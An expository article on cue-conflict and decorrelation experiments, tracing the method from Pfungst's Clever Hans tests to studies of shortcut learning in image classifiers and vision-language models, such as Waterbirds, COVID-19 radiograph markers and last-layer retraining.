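# Cue-conflict and decorrelation experiments: what they show about the properties neural networks track

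## How an experiment can separate a cue from the property it signals

Cue-conflict and decorrelation experiments test what a neural network responds to when two properties always or nearly always occurred together in its training data. A network that learned to recognize cows from photographs of cows on grass may respond to the animal, the grass or both, and high accuracy on similar photographs does not show which. The experimenter therefore builds inputs in which the two properties do not occur together, and records which property the network's output or an internal state follows. Psychologists used this method long before neural networks existed, and a 1904 investigation of a horse in Berlin already used most of it.

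### Clever Hans

The horse, Hans, belonged to a Mr. von Osten, who had taught it to answer questions by tapping a forefoot. Hans added, spelled, told the time and gave the weekday for any date, and experienced educators judged it to be at the level of a child of 13 or 14. Admirers had noticed that Hans did badly when the questioner did not know the answer, but they thought this was because the horse lost respect for such people.

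In *Clever Hans*, Oskar Pfungst started from the same observation, that a horse that can calculate and a horse that can read its questioner perform identically as long as the questioner knows the answer. Pfungst showed Hans cards with numerals that no person present could see, and alternated these trials with others in which the questioner had seen the card, to rule out fatigue or unwillingness as the cause of the failures. Hans tapped the right number in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it, and in 8% of 49 trials when the questioner did not. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans was in a position to know the total. He gave 3 right answers out of 31, compared with 29 out of 31 when the questioners also knew the total.

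This is a decorrelation experiment: it makes two normally linked properties vary independently. When the questioner doesn't know the answer, nothing they do carries information about it, but the card carries as much as before, so a horse that could read numerals would have done just as well. Pfungst did not yet need to know what the signal was, because the test removed every signal from the questioner, whether Hans saw, heard or smelled it. Bystanders could still give signals, however. Hans got 4 dates right in 14 calendar tests, and it turned out that his keeper had been present and knew the weekdays in question.

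To find out which sense Hans was using, Pfungst fitted him with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 6% of the 35 trials when he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 89% of the 56 when he could. He wore the blinders throughout, so discomfort does not explain the difference. In an earlier test with smaller blinders, Hans was right in 24% of the trials with the questioner out of sight and 82% of those with the questioner in view. But in 39 of the 108 trials nobody could tell whether he had peered round the edge, and he was right in 72% of those. Von Osten counted these doubtful trials as "not seen", which raised the success rate without sight of the questioner to just over half and made Hans look independent of visual signs.

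Pfungst then found the signal by watching von Osten closely. People who ask a horse a question lean forward slightly to watch its hoof, and when the expected tap comes, they unknowingly jerk their heads up a tiny amount. Hans started tapping at the first movement and stopped at the second. Once Pfungst could make these movements deliberately, he could use them to signal a wrong answer. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4 and did not straighten up until the count had reached 14, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six tests of this kind had similar results.

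### Looking inside a network

Pfungst could observe only the horse's behavior, but an experimenter studying an artificial network can also inspect its internal states. Describing those states requires some terms.

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cow", through a series of layers. Each layer is a list of numbers, called activations, which the network computes from the previous list using weights adjusted during training. If a hidden layer, one between the input and output, has 512 numbers, each input corresponds to a point in a 512-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space. Similar inputs often land near each other, and a region where they gather is called a cluster. Philosophers distinguish a vehicle, the internal state that represents something, from its content, what it represents. A cluster is a vehicle.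 Even if all the cow photographs fall into one cluster, its content could be cows or grass, because the photographs share both.

The grass is a proximal cue, a feature of the input, such as a texture, a background or a word, that usually occurs with the property of interest. Being a cow is a distal property, a property in the world that the cue is evidence for. For a sentence, the distal property might be that it is true. A network tracks a property if its output or internal state varies with that property across inputs, including inputs that lack what usually accompanies it.

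The standard tool for reading an activation space is the probe, which Belinkov (2021) defines in *Probing Classifiers*. An original model *f* maps an input *x* to a prediction and produces activations *f*<sub>l</sub>(*x*) at layer *l*. A researcher leaves *f* unchanged and trains a second, usually simple, classifier *g* to predict some property *z* from those activations, using examples labeled for *z*. In the simplest case *g* is linear, so training it means searching for one direction in activation space along which examples with the property separate from examples without it.

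Researchers often report a probe's success as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the share of positive-negative pairs in which the positive case has the higher score. Suppose a cow probe gives three cow photographs the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two photographs without cows 0.5 and 0.2. The cow photograph has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Perfect ranking gives 1 and chance gives 0.5. A value of 0 means that the ranking is reversed, which is as informative as a value of 1. A probe that detected grass instead of cows would score near 0 on photographs with the cows on sand and the other animals on grass.

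A network *encodes* a property if someone can read it from the activations, and *uses* it if the output depends on it. A successful probe shows only that the network encodes the property. As Belinkov points out, the researcher trains the probe after the network and separately from it, and the result no longer involves the task the network was trained for. In practice, a network can encode a property without using it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, studied models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found that they encoded linguistic properties the task did not require. In synthetic tasks, a probe could read such properties well above chance even when they occurred in the data as random noise. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) explains that a later layer can also undo a separation made by an earlier one, by mapping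 both groups of activations to the same output.

Testing for use takes an intervention. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe two. Amnesic probing takes the direction *w* that a probe has found and removes it from the activation vector *h*:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

If the network then does worse at its task, the removed information contributed. If nothing changes, the network may still have used that information, because a second copy elsewhere can sustain the behavior. Activation patching instead copies the component along *w* from an input that has the property into the processing of an input that lacks it. A shift in the output toward the property suggests that the network uses the copied component.

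However, an intervention based on a property can change a model's output even if the model never uses that property. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes a hypothetical language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number, with an added neuron that registers gender but doesn't affect the output. A method that searches for the right direction to intervene on can link this neuron to the direction that controls verb number. Interventions based on gender will then change the verb.

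### A worked example

How much a test reveals about the output depends on how often the two properties disagree. Take a test set with equal numbers of cows and other animals. In a share *p* of the photographs, the background agrees with the animal (grass behind the cows, none behind the others), and in the remaining 1 − *p* it disagrees. A network that follows only the background, answering "cow" whenever there is grass, is right exactly when the two agree, so its accuracy is *p*. One that follows only the animal has an accuracy of 1 at every *p*. Most real networks presumably lie between these extremes. A network that follows the background in a share *r* of the disagreeing photographs and the animal in all the rest has an accuracy of 1 − *r*(1 − *p*).

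| Share aligned (*p*) | Disagreeing photographs per 1,000 | Cue-reader | Property-reader | Mixed (*r* = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.95 | 50 | 95% | 100% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 500 | 50% | 100% | 80% |
| 0 | 1,000 | 0% | 100% | 60% |

At *p* = 1 the candidates give the same answers, however large the test set is. At *p* = 0.95 the cue-reader looks like a good classifier that makes a few mistakes. On balanced data (*p* = 0.5) its accuracy falls to chance, but so does that of a network that has learned nothing and guesses. Scoring the aligned and conflicting photographs separately distinguishes the two, because the cue-reader gets every aligned photograph right and every conflicting one wrong, while the guesser gets about half of each right. All-conflict data distinguishes them with a single score. A score of 0 there is strong evidence of cue-reading, since a network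 with only two possible answers must be using some signal to be wrong every time.

The formula for the mixed case assumes that every error comes from the cue. A network that also confuses cows with horses will appear to have a higher *r* than it does, which is one reason to report aligned and disagreeing inputs separately. Sampling also adds noise. If the backgrounds of 100 photographs are independent of the animals, the share that agree still has a standard deviation of five percentage points. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) raises the equivalent problem for training data, where features that are independent of the label in the population still correlate with it by chance in any finite sample.

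### Four designs

A **cue-conflict test** puts both cues into one input and makes them point to different answers, as when an image gives one animal's shape the skin texture of another, or when Hans hears a sum that makes 7 but sees the signal for 14. The test shows which cue determines the answer, but not that the other has no influence, since a network may weigh both. The experimenter also chooses how strong each cue is, so pairing a faint outline with a vivid texture could be enough to decide the result.

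In a **suppression test**, the experimenter removes or weakens one cue without adding a conflicting one, as the blinders did and as a plain gray background behind a cow does. The other cue should stay intact, so that the fall in accuracy measures how much the network needed the missing one. Partial removal, as with the small blinders, can distort this measurement. Some of the fall may also come from the change itself, since a gray background is new to a network that wasn't trained on one. Pfungst controlled for this with trials in which the horse wore blinders but could still see the questioner, and a suppression test on a network needs a comparable control. A result in which accuracy doesn't fall is also ambiguous, because the network may rely on the cue when it is present and use another when it is absent.

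**Decorrelation** changes how often two properties occur together across a whole dataset. For example, an experimenter can change how often cows appear with grass while keeping each as common as before. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* uses a typical version, with synthetic inputs in which a spurious cue agrees with the label at a set rate during training and about half the time at test. The result is a fair measure of overall reliance on the cue because it averages over many inputs, none of which has to look strange. However, it covers only the links that the experimenter thought to break, and others can easily survive, as with the keeper in the calendar tests. Decorrelating the test data examines the network as it is, whereas decorrelating the training data produces a different network, because the cue is then less useful for predicting the training labels. That network's behavior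 is weak evidence about the original.

A **counterfactual input** is an edited version of an existing input, and the experimenter compares the network's outputs on the two. For example, the experimenter changes the grass in a photograph of a cow to sand and leaves the cow, the lighting and the framing alone. Any difference between the outputs is the effect of the edit on that particular input, which an average over a dataset cannot isolate. This requires a clean edit, because a visible seam around the cow would be a second change. An edited image whose background conflicts with the animal is also a conflict input, but the counterfactual design pairs it with a matched original.

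All four have the same limit when the property of interest is distal. An experimenter can replace the grass around a cow, but cannot change whether the animal is a cow while keeping every pixel the same. A distal property reaches a network only through features of the input, so calling the network a property-reader means that its answer continues to depend on the animal as particular cues are added or removed. A finite set of tests can support that claim only for the cues it varied.

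### Where "proximal" and "distal" come from

The two words come from the psychology of perception, and National Academies Press' *James Jerome Gibson* credits Fritz Heider with introducing them. Wolf (2003), in *Fritz Heider and Egon Brunswik*, traces the underlying idea to papers Heider published in 1926 and 1930. These came before Egon Brunswik's better-known "lens model" of 1934 and 1952, in which a perceiver combines the scattered cues from an object into one judgment.

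Heider (1939), in *Environmental Determinants in Psychological Theories*, gives a small example of a decorrelation experiment. A particle travels through three points, and an observer may describe it as moving toward one object or away from another. The observer can find out which description is right by putting the particle somewhere else and seeing which way it goes. Heider also recognized the limit just described. He called purely distal determination absurd because it would mean perception without stimulation of the senses.

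Brunswik (1956), in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, named the possible arrangements. An object's size is distal, and the size of its image on the retina is proximal. When an observer sees two lines at the same distance, the two sizes are "tied", meaning they correlate perfectly, so nobody can tell which one the observer is judging. This is the case *p* = 1. Placing the lines at different distances "interlocks" the variables, so that equal objects cast unequal images, which is a conflict test. "Untying" the variables reduces their correlation to zero. Brunswik considered even the interlocked experiment tied to the experimenter's arbitrary choice of sizes and distances. He wanted researchers to sample situations from the observer's ordinary surroundings as carefully as they sample people.

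Experiments of this kind on neural networks, where the input takes the place of the retina, have led to four views. The first is that networks learn shortcuts, decision rules that work on the training distribution but fail when the cue and the intended property no longer occur together. The second is that networks often encode the distal property in their hidden layers but don't use it in their output. The third is that a cluster's content depends on the history of training and the task it served, so behavior on a conflict input isn't enough to determine that content. The fourth is that when two properties always occur together in the training data, the data may not determine which one the network tracks.

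## The view that networks settle on surface shortcuts

According to the first view, a network trained to recognize cows usually learns to respond to whatever happens to separate the training classes, which is often something about the scene or the image file. By 2020 researchers had reported many failures of this kind under different names. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued that these failures were symptoms of a single problem.

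### Four levels of decision rules

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules by the tests they pass, and illustrate this with a small task. A three-layer network has to classify pictures as stars or moons. In the training pictures, stars appear only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right.

The widest level contains every possible rule, including useless ones. Answering "star" whenever there is a white pixel, for example, relies on an uninformative feature, since the moons are white too. The next level contains the rules that classify the training pictures correctly. Some of these rely on accidents of those pictures and fail on new ones, which is overfitting. Researchers check for overfitting with an i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) test set, a random sample from the same source that they keep out of training. The third level contains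 the rules that also pass this test. In the example, these include judging by shape, by location, and by the number of white pixels, which works because the moons are smaller than the stars. The fourth level is the intended solution, here shape, which also works on out-of-distribution pictures, those that differ systematically from the training data. Location and pixel count, which reach only the third level, are shortcuts.

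The network learned to classify shapes by their location. It did very well on new pictures that kept the original link between location and shape, but fell to chance accuracy when location no longer predicted shape.

A good score on an i.i.d. test set can't rule out a shortcut, because the test set has the same correlations as the training data. It is like the cow photographs with *p* at or near 1, where the shortcut and the intended feature always or almost always appear together.

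Geirhos and colleagues accept that people decide which rule a network is intended to learn, and that the network could not infer this from the training pictures. A rule is therefore a shortcut only relative to somebody's purpose. Experiments can still test whether networks take shortcuts, because an experimenter can state the purpose beforehand and then change the cue.

They give two reasons to expect shortcuts almost everywhere. First, natural data offers many opportunities for them. Cows graze on grassland, so making a dataset a thousand times larger mostly adds more cows on grass. Second, a network trained to discriminate between classes needs only some feature that separates them, and need not learn what a whole cow looks like. Why it picks one such feature over another is a separate question. They also cite networks that classify an image of a cat with elephant skin as an elephant, though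 that result depends on how experimenters make the images.

### A source tag and a blue border

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes one of the best-known cases. The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backward through a model and divides its output *f*(*x*) among the input pixels, so that the pixels' relevance scores *R*<sub>p</sub> add up to *f*(*x*). Plotting the scores over the photograph gives a heatmap of what the answer depended on.

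Researchers compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model, after training both on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs. Both recognized horses well. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector model's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a previously unnoticed tag naming their source. Cutting out the tag lowered the Fisher vector model's score for "horse" considerably but hardly changed the network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector model's answer from "car" to "horse".

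The classifier that relied on the tag in this famous example was not a neural network. The network trained on the same photographs did not rely on the tag, but it used a different shortcut. Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered the heatmaps by similarity, so that each cluster corresponded to one way of reaching an answer. For airplanes, one cluster highlighted the padding that software adds at the edges of photographs to make them square. Around airplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue, like the sky. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. People had already looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes and missed this shortcut.

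### Familiar and unfamiliar backgrounds

Tags and padding are quirks of one dataset that its owners could clean up. Backgrounds are harder to dismiss because every photograph has one.

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used 57,868 images from 20 camera traps in the American Southwest. A camera trap stays in one place and takes pictures when heat or motion triggers it, so its background barely changes. They trained a classifier on images from ten locations, then tested it on images taken at those locations on other days and on images from nine new locations. The error rate was 19.06% at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones. When they cropped the images to a box around the animal, the rates fell to 8.14% and 19.56%.

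Cropping cut the gap from 22 percentage points to 11, as expected if the background was partly responsible. But errors on the cropped images still more than doubled at new locations. The crops contain some background, and new locations also differ in lighting and often in camera type. The experiment therefore shows that the classifier depended on something about the location, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the background. *WildIng* (2026) uses these images, together with photographs from the Serengeti, to test recognition across regions.

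Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, isolated the background by cutting objects out of their photographs and pasting them into others. They grouped ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle. The table gives the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on all of ImageNet and the other only on photographs in the nine classes.

| Test images | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
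|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |
| Object on another background from its own class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |

The third row is the control. Pasting an object into a new picture lowered the ImageNet network's accuracy by 14 points even when the new background suited the object. Its accuracy fell 20 points between the originals and the random backgrounds, so only 6 of those points can be attributed to misleading backgrounds. For the other network, the drop from matched to random backgrounds was 14 points. The two networks are equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but by this measure the second relies on the background more than twice as much. Xiao and colleagues examined whether finer classes or more data explained the difference and found no evidence for either.

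They also searched for the worst background for each object, and for 87.5% of objects they found one that made the network name the background's class instead. This worst-case figure is much higher than the average effect. Training on randomly paired objects and backgrounds raised accuracy on such images by 17.3 points and reduced accuracy on backgrounds alone to about 15%, close to the 11% expected from guessing. But the resulting network did worse on ordinary photographs.

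### Waterbirds

The experiments so far used whatever correlations their photographs contained. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) instead built a dataset with a correlation of known strength. They cut birds out of an existing set of photographs and labeled seabirds and waterfowl "waterbird" and all others "landbird". They then pasted each bird onto a water scene (ocean or natural lake) or a land scene (bamboo or broadleaf forest) from another collection. In the training set of 4,795 images, 95% of landbirds are on land and 95% of waterbirds are on water, which leaves only 56 waterbirds on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so that even the combinations that are rare in training have enough images to measure.

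The bird and the background define four groups, and researchers report accuracy on the worst group alongside the average. The average weights each group by its share of the *training* set. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of that set, so a network could misclassify all of them and still average nearly 99%. A network with standard training averaged 97.3% but scored 60.0% on its worst group.

That 60% depends heavily on how long the network trains and how tightly its training is constrained. The standard network classified every training image correctly, including the exceptions. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, so that the network could not fit every exception, average accuracy was still 93.8% but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. Random guessing would score 50%, so something other than the bird decided nearly every answer in that group. The background is the obvious candidate,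 but landbirds also outnumber waterbirds by about three to one, and a bias toward the more common class would lower accuracy on waterbirds on land as well.

Sagawa and colleagues then changed the training objective. Standard training minimizes the average loss, a measure of error, over all examples. Their alternative, group distributionally robust optimization, minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

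min<sub>θ</sub> max<sub>g</sub> E<sub>g</sub>[loss(θ)]

Here θ stands for the network's weights and E<sub>g</sub> for the average over group *g*. The method requires someone to label the background of every training image. It also works well only with early stopping or another restraint on fitting, because a network with no training errors already has the lowest possible loss in every group. With early stopping, it raised worst-group accuracy from 6.7% to 86.0%, with average accuracy at 93.2%. The same architecture trained on the same photographs can therefore fail almost always on the rare group or mostly succeed, so a low score is weak evidence about what the architecture can learn. Retraining just the last layer also raises the score, which matters to the second view.

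Waterbirds is still in use, although some of its original labels were wrong. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports results on both the original and a corrected version. When another of its tests changed the mix of species within the rare group, worst-group accuracy fell notably for most existing methods, even though the networks had been trained to cope with a misleading background.

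### Chest radiographs

Some of the most worrying cases came from medical imaging, because researchers often took images of healthy and sick patients from separate sources. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way as several published COVID-19 detectors. The positive radiographs came from a collection of journal figures and web pages, and the negative ones from a single US hospital, so any systematic difference between the two sources coincided perfectly with the diagnosis.

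The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on radiographs from Spain. Simpler models showed the same gap, so excess complexity was not the cause. The gap also persisted when the researchers counted a Spanish radiograph as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, so different definitions of "positive" in the two datasets were unlikely to explain it.

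Heatmaps highlighted the laterality markers, the letters that label the left or right side of the body on a radiograph. The style of these markers differed between sources. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative radiograph. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size in each image, and no more than four had a larger effect.

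They also found that some shortcuts still work at a different hospital. The patient's position in the frame differed between positive and negative images in both datasets, so a network that uses position would keep part of its accuracy in Spain for the wrong reason. This complicates the fourth level of the taxonomy, because an out-of-distribution test excludes only shortcuts that fail on the new data.

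### Shortcuts without labels

In all these cases people supplied the labels, so the labels might be the source of the shortcuts. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) examines models that learn without labels for the final task. Developers often build classifiers on such a model's activations, so a flaw in the activations can spread to every classifier that uses them.

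Kauffmann and colleagues trained a COVID-19 classifier on the activations of PubMedCLIP, a model pretrained on a large collection of medical images. The classifier was 88.6% accurate with the two classes weighted equally. However, on images from the more varied of its two data sources, it wrongly identified 40% of the patients without COVID-19 as having it. They then used a version of relevance propagation that explains why a model gives two images similar activations, instead of why it gives one image a label. They found that PubMedCLIP gave pairs of COVID-19 radiographs similar activations because both had writing on them.

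General-purpose models had similar problems. CLIP, which learns by matching images to captions, produced similar activations for two photographs of garbage trucks because both had a logo in the corner. When the researchers added the logo to every truck picture, so that it no longer helped tell them apart, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. CLIP's activations for photographs of fish were similar because of the people holding the fish. Two other models did not depend on the logo, so Kauffmann and colleagues blamed the training method more than the data. For example, captions often repeat text visible in the picture, so reading that text helps CLIP with its training task.

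This result extends the view from outputs to activations. However, accuracy falls only modestly, and explaining why two images are similar does not show everything the activations encode.

### Newer models and larger datasets

Xiao and colleagues had found that more accurate networks tended to depend less on backgrounds, which gave some reason to expect the problem to fade. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, tested this on five families of recent models, mostly by varying the objects around the target instead of the background. They scored how typical each pair of objects is with normalized pointwise mutual information:

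NPMI(*i*, *j*) = log[*p*(*i*, *j*) / (*p*(*i*) *p*(*j*))] / −log *p*(*i*, *j*)

Here *p*(*i*, *j*) is the share of photographs that contain both objects. If two objects each appear in 2% of photographs and appear together in 1%, the score is 0.70. The score is 0 if they appear together as often as chance predicts, and negative if they appear together less often.

On real photographs, every model family did worse, by 5.4 to 11.0 points, when an object appeared with things it is not usually seen with. More training data did not narrow this gap, which was 9.5 points for CLIP, trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, and 11.0 for OpenCLIP, trained on two billion. The gap was smaller for larger models but did not disappear.

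Real photographs with unusual combinations of objects may be harder for other reasons, so Gairola and colleagues also generated 5,523 artificial scenes. A version of the image model DINOv3 trained to name objects scored about 92 on objects shown alone, 88.6 on objects with four typical companions, and 48.0 on objects with four atypical ones. For LLaVA-OneVision, which takes both images and text, the gaps were smaller and did not grow with the number of companions. On an early version of the benchmark, the researchers asked people to list what they saw in scenes with a lone object and in scenes whose objects never occur together in the training photographs. People found the main object in 98.3% of the lone-object scenes and 97.3% of the others, while DINOv3 fell from 98.0% to 67.0%. Training on images with pasted-in objects removed DINOv3's gap on the artificial scenes but only reduced the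 gap on real photographs from 5.5 points to about 4.

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, pasted objects into scenes whose original class was increasingly distant from the object's. They measured the distance between two classes by how differently ten trained classifiers weight features for each. Accuracy fell steadily in all 35 models, by 9 to 19 points from the closest pairings to the most distant. Distances taken from a dictionary-like hierarchy of word meanings gave a different curve, so the steady decline holds for distance measured from classifier weights, but not for every measure of how unrelated two classes are.

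Models that answer questions about images in words show similar effects, but the effects are harder to measure. Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, took 50 yes-or-no questions about whether an image contains an object. They kept the images but changed the objects asked about to ones that clash with the scene, such as a vehicle on a baseball field or a sheep in a field that held only a cow. GPT-5's F1 score, which combines missed objects and false alarms, fell from 100 to about 61, and three open models fell from 96 or more to about 58. Li and colleagues argue that visual difficulty can't explain this because the images are identical. But the questions ask about different objects, and a sheep is easy to confuse with a cow. In their full benchmark of 2,000 questions, where GPT-5 scored 78.6, the present objects all come from the smaller half of those in each image, so some of the difficulty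 is probably due to size.

For *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) went through GPT-4o's errors on standard question sets and selected 124 that seemed to come from a misleading association, such as calling the weather rainy because someone holds an umbrella in the sun. None of 15 models got more than 37.9% of these questions right, less than the 40.7% expected from guessing, although they scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions. The low scores are hard to interpret because of how the questions were selected, especially for GPT-4o, whose mistakes supplied them. Comparing generated images of the same situation with and without the misleading feature gives better evidence. But Yang and colleagues kept only cases in which at least one of three models scored at least 30 points lower when the feature was present, so the benchmark shows that such associations exist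 but not how common they are.

A cue can also make a model report something that isn't there. *SpurLens* (2025), which searches for such cues automatically, found that a bird feeder leads the model LLaVA to report a bird. The cue can also be in the text that accompanies an image. *DO-Bench* (2026) keeps the image fixed while the text suggests increasingly strongly that an object should be absent. As the suggestion grew stronger, many open models more often denied that clearly visible objects were there, while closed models were more stable.

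The newest closed model that Li and colleagues tested is GPT-5, and o3 and o4-mini are among the newest that Yang and colleagues tested. So their results don't show how large the problem is in the strongest models of late 2026.

### When context is evidence

Reliance on context, which most of these benchmarks treat as a fault, is arguably often good inference. A brown shape in a pasture is probably a cow. People use context too. Geirhos and colleagues note that people react faster to objects in expected surroundings.

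Even an ideal classifier would do worse on the rare group in Waterbirds, waterbirds on land, than on average, so a gap between the two scores does not by itself show that a network relies on a shortcut. If the 56 waterbirds on land in the training set are 5% of all its waterbirds, the set has about 1,120 waterbirds and 3,675 landbirds, with about 3,490 of the landbirds on land. The odds that a bird on land is a landbird are then about 62 to 1 before considering its appearance. To make as few mistakes as possible, a classifier should call a bird on land a waterbird only if its visible features are more than 62 times as likely for a waterbird as for a landbird. A sharp picture of a pelican easily meets this threshold, but a blurred silhouette does not, so the best answer for the silhouette is "landbird", although it will sometimes be wrong.

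Removing context also hurts performance. Xiao and colleagues found that on about 35% of test images, the network was right about the original photograph but wrong about the same object on a random background, though the pasting itself must have caused some of those errors. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on their misleading cases, its accuracy on new cases of that kind rose from 35% to 78%, but its overall performance fell by 14 points.

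The objection is right that a background's influence does not show that the network has failed to learn to recognize cows. It is much weaker when the object is clearly visible. In Gairola and colleagues' test, people lost one point on the strange scenes and DINOv3 lost 31, so the images contained ample evidence of the object, and sensible use of context should not have overridden it. The objection also assumes that the correlation will hold wherever the network is used. A laterality marker was excellent evidence of COVID-19 in one assembled dataset but is worthless for diagnosing it in a clinic. Developers have no reason to object to the shortcut if they know that the network will only see the original distribution, but few of them know this.

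### Errors that leave the internal state open

In the better-controlled cases, the object stays the same while the cue changes, and the network's answer changes with the cue, which shows that the output depends on it. But when a network mislabels a cow on a beach, it may have failed to encode the cow, or it may have encoded the cow and given more weight to the beach.

There is evidence that vision-language models often have visual abilities they don't use. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on images that break familiar regularities. The researchers put a few worked examples in the prompt to direct the model toward the visual evidence, without changing its weights. The accuracy of Qwen3-VL 235B, a large open model, rose by 27.2 points on these images and hardly changed on ordinary ones. A few examples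 can't teach a model to see, so in many of these cases the model must already have had the visual ability. Where the ability was weak or absent, the examples helped little.

Bersch and colleagues studied a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches, processes them in parallel and collects the result in a summary vector. They applied the network's final classifier to each patch to see which class it supported. In some errors, which they call "found but lost", many patches supported the correct class but the summary vector was classified as something else. The correct class was still among the summary vector's top five in 98.7% of these cases. A rule that sometimes replaced the network's first choice with its second, depending partly on how tightly the second choice's patches clustered, corrected 4,277 of these errors and made 456 correct answers wrong.

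However, most of the decline with distance came from errors in which few patches pointed to the object at all. These errors became more common as the background became less suitable. This fits the shortcut view better, although the final classifier can detect an object in a patch only if the patch encodes it in the form the classifier uses.

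## The view that networks encode the distal property and fail to use it

Bersch and colleagues relied on a network's own final classifier. Supporters of this view instead train a new classifier on the network's activations, and often find that it can identify the intended property well. They conclude that a wrong answer on a conflict input shows only that other information had more influence on the output, and that the network may still encode the intended property. If they are right, changing the last step of the computation could fix the error without retraining the rest.

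### Retraining the last layer

The best-known evidence comes from Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. In a typical image classifier, all the layers but the last turn an image into a list of numbers, its features. The last layer multiplies the features by a set of weights for each class and adds up the results, which gives each class a score called a logit. The class with the highest logit is the answer. Kirichenko and colleagues change only these last weights:

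1. They train the whole network in the ordinary way, on data with the misleading correlation.
2. They discard the last layer and freeze the others, so the features can no longer change.
3. They assemble a small dataset in which all groups are the same size. For Waterbirds, this means about 500 images in which the background carries no information about the bird.
4. They fit a new last layer to the frozen features of these images, with a penalty that pushes many of the weights to zero. They do this ten times with different balanced samples and average the weights.
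5. They compare worst-group accuracy before and after on test images.

The new last layer is a linear probe trained on decorrelated data, and its outputs are then used as the network's answers. The table shows the results on two image datasets and two text datasets.

| Dataset and task | Misleading cue | Worst group, before → after | Average, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: type of bird | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
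| CelebA: blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| MultiNLI: how two sentences relate | Negation words | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| CivilComments: toxic comment or not | Mention of a demographic group | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

Because the features stayed the same, the whole improvement comes from weighting them differently. Average scores fell because they give most weight to the groups in which the cue helps. The worst-group scores are close to those of group distributionally robust optimization, which changes how the entire network trains and reaches 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA. A 2022 follow-up, *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used last-layer retraining to compare features and, according to Kirichenko and colleagues, found that ordinary training produces features about as good as those from the specialized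 methods. *HSFM* (2026) builds a repair method on the same premise, leaving the network frozen and adjusting the activations on which the last layer trains.

Networks can learn features of the bird even when the training data contain no exceptions to the correlation between bird and background. Kirichenko and colleagues removed every waterbird on land and every landbird on water from Waterbirds and trained a network on the remaining images. Its worst-group accuracy was 31.9%, and refitting the last layer on a balanced set raised it to 89.9%.

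### Outweighed or unused

Refitting the last layer changes the network, so the refitted network's success does not show what the original last layer was doing. Kirichenko and colleagues also ran a suppression test that leaves the original network intact and replaces each image's background with plain gray. A network trained on the usual 95% correlation scored 73.8% on its worst group with backgrounds and 93.7% without them. A network trained on a perfect correlation scored 38.4% with backgrounds and 94% without them. A network trained only on birds against gray reached 95.5%.

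The original last layer therefore did respond to the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the logit for a complete picture was approximately the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone, which suggests how the background could still determine the answer. If a waterbird adds 2 points in favor of "waterbird" and a forest subtracts 3, the total is −1 and the network answers incorrectly. On gray, the same bird gives +2 and the network answers correctly. For Waterbirds, then, "fails to use" is too strong, since the network uses the bird but the background outweighs it.

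When Kirichenko and colleagues instead trained a network to name the background, the bird became the misleading cue. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4% with the birds present and 93.1% without them. So the errors on Waterbirds don't require a special preference for backgrounds.

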